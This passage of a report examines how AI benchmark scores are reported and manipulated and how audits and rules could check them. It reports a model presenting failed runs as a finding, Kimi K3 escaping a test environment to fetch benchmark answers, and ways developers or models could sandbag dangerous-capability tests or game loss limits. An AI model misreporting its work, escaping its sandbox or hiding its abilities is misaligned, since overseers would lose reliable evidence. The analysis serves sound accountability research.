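There is some evidence that the order holds without equal preparation. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that carries Epoch AI's summary, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a program that fills in a model's missing scores from the available results. The program ordered two models correctly 88.0% of the time when they were at least two points apart on a benchmark, over 531,498 comparisons, and 92.1% of the time when they were at least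 five points apart. Those comparisons include far-apart pairs, which are easy to order, so the success rate for close rivals is probably lower.

How closely model rankings on two tests match also depends on how similar the tests are. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers so software can search and sort it, by how well they assigned subjects to library records. The rankings on two real collections had a correlation of 0.958. In an earlier check with fewer models, the correlation between results on SHELF's artificial records and on the real ones was lower, at 0.877 for one collection and 0.777 for the other.

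Rankings that combine several tests can also reverse the order of two models when other models are added, a weakness Hardt traces to the theory of voting. For example, a leaderboard might average each model's place on three tests. If Model A comes first, first and second, and Model B comes second, second and first, A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are then added that come last on the first two tests but place between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that test and its average becomes 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of places avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which tests the leaderboard includes.

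Sometimes the order changes because the models are good at different things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, although Fable 5.1 was better at programming. Preparing the models equally should not remove this difference, and a buyer of coding tools would want to see it.

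### Whether a higher score means better work

Epoch AI publishes that index, and its staff have tested how well it predicts performance at their own jobs. Anson Ho, a researcher there, began the project early in 2026 by giving some of his regular tasks to the best agents available, which failed all of them. *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for this kind of hand-judged test because benchmarks keep running into the same bottlenecks.

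A larger round followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

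Epoch AI judged the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have sent it back for revision on every task.

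An answer key would struggle to catch some mistakes. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who only checked that the experiment had run and the report had a conclusion might have passed it.

In the next round, Hong (2026) again tested six models and found a clearer separation between them. The results were published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of the index, but when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor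 on a data centre analysis. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

The reliability of the 17-point gap depends on how much the difference between the two models varies from task to task. If that difference had a standard deviation of 25 points, then with 11 tasks, as in October, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. So the result is decent evidence that Fable 5.2 was better at this work, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

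The evidence is also about one small research organisation, Epoch AI, which chose the tasks and set the standard. Epoch AI drops tasks once a model can do them reliably, and had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right in one try. The averages therefore describe the work that is still hard for AI and understate how much of the whole job it can do. However, Epoch AI had no obvious reason to make its own index look bad.

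Marking by hand is slow, and using a model instead would save time. But Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which fits Hardt's warning that AI judges favour themselves. Statisticians can correct for some of this bias by having people mark a sample. However, Hardt writes that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

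The Remote Labor Index similarly tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% when the index first appeared, but part of the rise may come from the stronger harnesses CAIS used with the newer models.

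These results match the benchmark scores on which model was best. Fable 5 also led GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, by about 5 points, but few readers would have guessed from that lead that it would complete two and a half times as many projects. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which impressed PitchBook's analysts, but it completed only 20 freelance projects to GPT-5.5's 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

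A benchmark lead can be a poor guide to how much better a model is in practice, because a client needs the whole job done. Suppose a client rejects a project if it fails any of ten requirements. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, delivers an acceptable project 35% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it succeeds 60% of the time. A five-point lead on a test of separate small tasks can therefore mean a 25-point lead on complete projects, or hardly any lead if the extra skill is in something the client does not need.

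Other practical tests do not always rank the same company first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. They write for SemiAnalysis, the industry newsletter that built the benchmark, and chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most. Epoch AI's tasks lean towards research and presentation. Both rankings may be right for the work they cover, but a buyer with a different kind of work would still have to run a trial.

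### The errors nobody has measured

Retests suggest that misstated scores are a small source of error. When outsiders use nearly the same settings as the developer, their results usually differ from the reported score by less than 4 points, though the gap was larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the test harness can shift scores far more, enough to reverse the order of two leading models. The gap between scoring well and producing finished work is larger still, although the studies of it cover few tasks and a narrow range of jobs.

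Retests reveal very little about selective reporting. Epoch AI and CAIS can repeat a test that a developer published, but they don't know how many other tests the developer ran and left out. If answers leaked into a model's training data, a rerun can also reproduce the inflated score, and for the leading closed models nobody outside the companies can tell how many points the leaked answers added.

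## Safety decisions, and reasons to report a low score

Developers also use test scores to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and with which safeguards. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI wrote that broken tasks are a concern partly because such results inform its deployment decisions, and a flawed test can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use.

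### How a wrong score could change a decision

Several developers have published safety frameworks that link release decisions to test results. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

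OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, as revised in April 2025. A model that reaches the "High" level in any area needs adequate safeguards before release. Automated tests give a first indication, and experts may then investigate further. Coding tests matter for the self-improvement category because a model that can do an engineer's work could speed up the development of its successors. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly for an earlier version of the framework, so the same score could be used to measure safety and to present a model's results at launch.

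Suppose a developer investigates any model that scores at least 75% on a coding test, and 30% of the test's tasks are broken. Model A solves 95% of the sound tasks and 10% of the broken ones, so it scores 69.5% and the developer doesn't investigate it. Model B solves 85% of the sound tasks, but it has memorized many of the original fixes and passes 60% of the broken ones. It scores 77.5%, so the developer investigates it, even though A is better at programming.

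Investigating B wastes some time, but missing A could lead the developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. A developer can reduce the risk by using several tests and expert judgment, but related benchmarks may share faults, as the two SWE-bench audits showed.

### Where safety results appear

The 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected include no safety tests, not even for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Developers usually report safety results in model cards or system cards, which have a smaller audience.

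Some 2026 launch tables include tests of dangerous abilities and present the scores as achievements. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes the hacking test ExploitBench, and Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 includes CyScenarioBench. A high score on these tests may give a security team a reason to buy the model and an official responsible for public safety a reason to restrict it.

Safety documents are hard to compare because developers build their own measures. For its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial guide to the model card, explains. The index gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts a model's score with a formula of this kind:

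expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula lets researchers compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with the public index because they include internal benchmarks. The estimated acceleration also depended on when Anthropic assumed the trend had changed. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6. Anthropic published both estimates, so readers could at least see how uncertain the acceleration was.

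METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, but other readers could not repeat the checks.

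In the autumn, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it means competition can make safety reports less complete even when a developer gives outsiders good access.

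Risk reports can also disclose more than launch announcements do. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered an unreleased model, Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, compares this with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Buyers have no use for this score because they can't buy Model 2, but the model could already have affected Anthropic's own research.

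### When a lower score is worth more

A high score on a test of a dangerous ability may lead to restrictions, a delayed release or bad press. Suppose each extra point on a hacking test brings a developer $10 million in sales, but crossing a safety threshold costs it $100 million. If its model scores less than 10 points above the threshold, the developer would earn more with a score just below it.

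A developer could get a low score by removing some of the ability being tested, by testing the model badly or by lying about the result. Safety rules are supposed to encourage the first. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed some of the ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model it released in October 2026, and published scores from before and after the removal.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. A version with ordinary training solved 90.5% of the tasks. For the public release, Moonshot removed security material from two stages of training, and that version solved 81.0%.

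AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) led with the reduction, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, wrote that the reduction made the release stand out. Moonshot had reasons to want such coverage. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* opens with high scores in coding and other work, so the lower hacking score was a secondary selling point.

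The reduction was small compared with the model's overall improvement. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. Further training would have added 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by about a sixth. Even so, the reduction put the released model behind DeepSeek's rival open model, which scored 85.7% and which the unreduced version would have beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do.

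The drop may also be partly luck. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 18 and 7). A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit, but if there were 21, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by only two tasks. Even if they had identical results on the other 19 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so a 9.5-point drop would not be statistically significant. The improvement from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to dismiss as luck.

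In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model on three simulated computer networks and found that it was still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that no open model had reached this level before. The result is compatible with Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and had stronger models by December. AISI did not test the version with ordinary training, so its result can't show how much the data removal reduced the model's hacking ability.

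### How a weak test understates ability

Developers can also get a low score without changing the model, by giving it little time, few attempts or poor tools. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". An honest evaluator may get the same low score by accident, so intent is hard to prove.

Government tests of Kimi K3 in July show that how capable a model appears at cyberattacks depends heavily on the measure used. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. On one simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, but Forkast reports that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10% and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with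 probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. That estimate is rough because it rests on one success in ten attempts, but the average step understates what a persistent attacker could do.

The tests also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a model that works slowly might run out before it finishes. K3 failed all 41 government tasks that required it to run its own code on a target, but solved a third of Moonshot's tasks with the same goal. Moonshot's tasks may have been easier, or its hints and repeated attempts may have helped. If a safety report gave only one of these results, readers' idea of the risk would depend heavily on which one it gave.

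An outsider can check for weak testing by comparing a developer's safety document with its launch announcement. The choice of harness can greatly change a score, as when a harness closer to OpenAI's products raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. If a developer used its best harness for such games and a basic one for hacking tests, readers should suspect that the hacking score was too low. They can make this comparison only if the developer publishes its settings.

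An evaluator with access to the model can raise the number of attempts and tokens step by step. If the score is still rising at the highest setting, the evaluator has not found the limit of the model's ability. The evaluator can also use the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict a model's score on one test from its other results. If the formula predicts 80% on a hacking test and the model gets 50%, the gap needs an explanation, though the developer may have honestly removed relevant material from the training data.

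Extra training can help distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one whose developer has hidden it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors run a short round of training to draw out hidden abilities. If a little training restores the skill, the model probably had most of it already. Anyone with enough computing power can try this on an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a closed model's developer would have to cooperate.

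### Scores as speed limits

Developers would have a much stronger incentive to score low if they agreed to slow down once a measure passed a limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits of this kind based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. As a first step, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) included OpenAI's own figures, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

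Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the *i*th token that actually comes next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

and its perplexity is e<sup>*L*</sup>. A loss of 0.7, for example, means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

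Pachocki expects important new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A model would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's range at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

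Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The most concrete is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

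Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token with a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. A subtler version could also work. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to symbols that make up 1% of the test text, that alone would add about 0.2 to its loss, enough to hide more than a year of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

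Honest measurements can also differ. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss per token of 0.70, and the one that splits it into 1,250 has 0.56. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide a shared set of test data.

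The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan therefore wants to track, alongside loss, a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

These measures cover more of what matters, but developers could also lower their scores on them. If models scoring above 60 on the Artificial Analysis index were forbidden, Claude Fable 5.1 would be allowed at its lowest effort setting, where it scored 58, but not at its highest. A weak test of whether a model can evade monitoring would produce a reassuringly low score. METR's experience suggests that the public might see little of the evidence about how much AI speeds up research.

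Pachocki's limits are only a proposal, so the claim that developers would manipulate them is still a prediction. It is plausible, since developers already choose favourable settings when a high score helps them. But if developers agreed to slow down, some measures would also change for honest reasons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power, and predicts that those numbers would shift if developers coordinated their pace.

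Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss. They expect people to notice the worst manipulation and improve the rule over time. They are more worried that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch manipulation, and even then they might not be able to tell whether a company had changed its training method to hide progress or to build a better model.

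## Common reporting rules and outside audits

Readers could check most published scores without a developer's training code, though auditors may need it to catch the subtlest manipulation. Readers need to know which version of the model took the test, the test settings, how many attempts and versions the developer tried, and how large the random error is. They also need to know whether test answers leaked, which tasks are faulty and who paid for the benchmark.

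Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.1, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven benchmarks. It gives only part of this information.

| What a reader needs | What the announcement gives |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Model names, but other Claude models completed some tasks, and the number is missing |
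| Test settings | Use of tools or strictness of grading for two benchmarks, but no effort levels in the table |
| Attempts per task and versions tried | Neither, for Anthropic's own runs |
| Uncertainty | A standard error for one benchmark |
| Contamination checks | None |
| Known task faults | None |
| Who paid for the benchmarks | Nothing |

The missing details make the scores harder to interpret. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards as Mythos 5.1, and the two versions scored 55.8% and 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difference of about three of the test's 66 tasks. The gap could be due to chance or to the safeguards, which passed cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8 and biology tasks to Opus 5. Readers could judge this better if they knew how many tasks were passed to those models. The row for Humanity's Last Exam also has no warning about the doubtful chemistry and biology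 answers that FutureHouse found in 2025.

Anthropic deserves credit for two footnotes. In one, it compares its own Terminal-Bench Science results for two older models with those on the public leaderboard, and they differ by 1.0 and 3.3 points. In the other, it explains that it left out a competitor's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, because the task files had changed. Some of the missing information may also be in the system card. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, includes Anthropic's account of how it removed test material from the training data. But a customer comparing products is more likely to read the launch post.

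A single disclosure can change how readers interpret a comparison. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI added that Fable 5.2's result excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. The true gap was larger if those tasks were harder than average, and smaller if they were easier.

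### Rules against picking the best result

Even with complete footnotes, readers would not learn about the scores a developer left out. Developers could address this by naming their tests before running them, so that they could not choose tests based on the results.

Medical research offers some evidence that such a rule works. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit from the treatment. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials showed a significant benefit. Other things also changed over those years, but registration made it harder for researchers to switch to whichever outcome looked best.

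An AI developer could get around the rule more easily, because it tests unfinished models throughout training and knows which benchmarks suit them long before launch. A standing list would be harder to exploit, because the developer would have to report the same benchmarks at every launch and explain any it dropped. OpenAI would then have had to explain why the GPT-6 Astra announcement omitted five of the nine tests in GPT-5.5's opening table.

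Critics of Arena proposed two rules for developers that enter many private versions of a model and publish the best score. One would cap the number of private versions, and the other, which Arena has not adopted, would ban developers from withdrawing scores. If a developer entered 27 identical versions and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be expected to exceed the model's true score by about 20 points. A cap of three versions would reduce that excess to about 8 points. A ban on withdrawals would not reduce it, but readers would see the other 26 scores and could discount the best one.

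Both rules have drawbacks. A cap also limits developers who are honestly trying to find the version people like best. A ban might lead developers to do more of their testing privately with paid raters, where outsiders would see no results.

### A common harness, and a second score

Running every model in one harness removes a large source of unfair comparisons. In its SWE-Bench Pro tests, CAIS gave each model the same software, eight processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and up to 100 minutes per task. It published these settings and its corrected copy of the tasks, so others can repeat the runs.

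The main objection is that a common harness can put some models at a disadvantage, as CAIS's harness did with OpenAI's models. A rule allowing only the common harness would hide the better performance customers get with a developer's own software.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes tests of computer speed, has for decades let processor makers report two scores. The "base" score requires the same compiler settings for every test program written in the same language, while the optional "peak" score allows the manufacturer to tune the settings for each program. An AI developer could likewise publish one score from a common harness and another from its own, as ARC Prize now does for its puzzle games. Buyers could then see how much of a lead depends on the developer's harness.

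### When to retire a benchmark

OpenAI stopped using two SWE-bench benchmarks while Anthropic led on both, which left its motives open to question. Decisions like these would be easier to trust if they followed published criteria. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven grounds for retiring a test:

- Top scores are close to the maximum.
- Models have memorised the test material.
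- The mix of answers is unbalanced, so a model can score well by always giving the most common one.
- Too many of the answers in the key are wrong.
- The task no longer matters or is effectively solved.
- An assumption behind the test no longer holds.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time.

A benchmark with errors may only need repairs. The paper cites research that found errors in 6.49% of all questions in MMLU, the general knowledge test, but in 57% of the virology questions examined. MMLU's maintainers could drop or correct the virology section, keep the rest, and give the test a new version number.

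Whoever retires a test would publish the evidence, the affected parts, a timetable, an alternative and advice on how to read old scores. Benchmark authors could appeal, and independent experts would review the case. OpenAI's February 2026 post on why it had dropped SWE-bench Verified met part of this standard. It gave reasons, examples and a replacement, but no full list of the faulty tasks.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds, so two companies could apply the same criteria and still disagree about, for example, whether 16% faulty tasks is enough to retire a test that 80% of the industry uses. Their framework also depends on a better benchmark being available. In an invented example from July 2025, they retire part of the original SWE-bench and recommend SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned seven months later.

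The paper also suggests that authorities could block access to models tested on retired benchmarks. That seems excessive, since customers would lose a useful product over an unreliable score in its advertising. A warning beside the score would address the problem more directly.

### Audit trails and construct validity

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would apply before a benchmark is retired. Every score would come with a record of how people checked the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the authors did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the record would include a second score for those alone. Ganhotra would also apply the rule to developers' internal benchmarks.

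The second score could change a ranking. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken. Model A scores 80% overall and 85% on the sound tasks, while Model B scores 78% overall and 92% on the sound tasks. A leads on the usual leaderboard, but B is better at the tasks that work. If *S* is the overall score, *C* the score on sound tasks and *f* the broken share, the model's score on the broken tasks is

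(*S* − (1 − *f*)*C*) / *f*

That comes to 68% for A and 45% for B. A's success on broken tasks would be a good reason to check whether it had memorised the answers.

An audit trail cannot establish whether a test measures what people think it measures, even if the test is sound and leak-free. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite, 29 experts examined papers from six leading conferences. While 78.2% of the papers defined the ability being tested, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the test measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

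These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, including many in launch tables.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into an eight-part checklist. Benchmark authors should define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused material, prepare for leaks, report uncertainty, study the models' errors and justify the link between the test and real use. The advice on representative tasks applies to AIME, the competition behind the most popular benchmark in 2025's launch announcements. Contestants cannot use calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not show that a model can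 handle awkward numbers.

The authors don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they want benchmark creators to publish the completed checklist and explain any items they skipped. That would help a buyer decide whether a test is relevant, but it would not show whether a developer ran the test fairly.

### Who could enforce the rules

Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already check developers' claims to customers about what their models can do. They can set their own rules and refuse to list a model, but they can't make a developer disclose unpublished results.

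An industry standards body could go further by controlling the use of its test's name and results. SPEC's rules cover performance claims made to customers. In 2024, it enforced its rules against Intel, a major member, by attaching a notice to more than 2,600 results for Intel processors after finding that the company's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one of the test programs. No comparable body oversees the benchmarks in leading AI developers' launch tables.

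The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should assess severe risks, often with help from outside evaluators. Its transparency chapter covers technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on a model. The code does not regulate benchmark scores in advertising. San Joaquin and colleagues want the EU's AI Office to keep a list of retired benchmarks, but their plan for the office also concentrates on safety, especially tests of dangerous abilities. The section on EU rules in Anthropic's announcement for Fable 5.1 concerns watermarks in generated text.

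In the United States, six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

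In December, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments are about safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a promise of controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that these controls work without checking any of the benchmark scores that developers publish when they launch a model.

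### Advertising and securities law

Regulators have applied laws against misleading advertising to the accuracy figures that AI companies give customers. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing on general text had found it to be 53% accurate. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, over its claims of a very low error rate. The settlement requires the company to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

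Buyers have also sued over computer benchmarks. Intel agreed in 2014 to pay $15 each to some buyers of Pentium 4 computers, who accused it of manipulating test scores. In 2019, Samsung settled a case over software that made its Galaxy S4 phone run faster when it detected a benchmark, and offered owners up to $10. These sums were too small to deter companies of that size, but the cases show that a benchmark score can legally count as an advertising claim.

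There seems to be no public case of this kind over a leading AI developer's benchmark table. The numbers in such tables are usually accurate, so a complaint would have to rest on what the developer left out. US law allows such a complaint, since an advertisement can deceive through its overall impression even if each statement is true. But a court would probably dismiss Anthropic's claim to have "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" as ordinary sales talk. Rivals know enough to bring a strong case, but most publish similar tables and might be sued in return.

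EU law on comparative advertising is stricter in one respect, because it requires comparisons with a competitor to use features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". In 2006, the EU's highest court ruled that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where to check them. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Claude on secret database tasks looks hard to reconcile with that requirement, although no court has considered it.

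Securities law covers what companies tell investors. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI, but neither case involved benchmarks. Investors suing over a score would generally have to show that it was misleading, that it mattered to their decision and that it caused their loss. It would be difficult to prove that the score caused the loss, because a developer's share price responds to the quality of its models as well as to their scores.

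### Cost, access and independence

Outside tests of the best models are expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that running the organisation's main index on the model used 28.3 billion tokens of input and 275 million tokens of output. At the listed prices, the output cost $11,000. The input would add about $4,500 if all of it qualified for the discount on stored text, and about $226,000 if none did. Nine runs, roughly the number needed to detect a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, would cost nine times as much. A large developer can easily afford this, but it is often too expensive for a university group.

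Funding an outside audit does not help if the evaluator cannot access the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, so any score published for Fable 5 on that benchmark would have been the fallback model's. An audit rule would therefore need to give approved evaluators access to the model without its safeguards, under conditions strict enough to prevent misuse.

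Auditors who depend on a developer for fees or access have a reason to avoid upsetting it. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI delayed disclosure of its funding for FrontierMath, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's public assessment of its research. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants and changed the system for a random half of those that required audits. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went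 on to pollute less.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which was most important. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure than a language model's abilities. But AI developers could copy the arrangement without much difficulty by paying into a common fund, letting an outside body assign the auditors, and having a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests.

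Better enforcement would also make high scores on the chosen tests more valuable. If every developer had to report the same ten benchmarks, run in the same harness, each would have a stronger reason to train for those ten. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without bad faith, because researchers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular test, and those methods gradually become specialised to it. Disclosure alone would not keep the answers out of training data, so common rules work best with tasks that developers have not seen.

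## Hidden, refreshed and interactive tests

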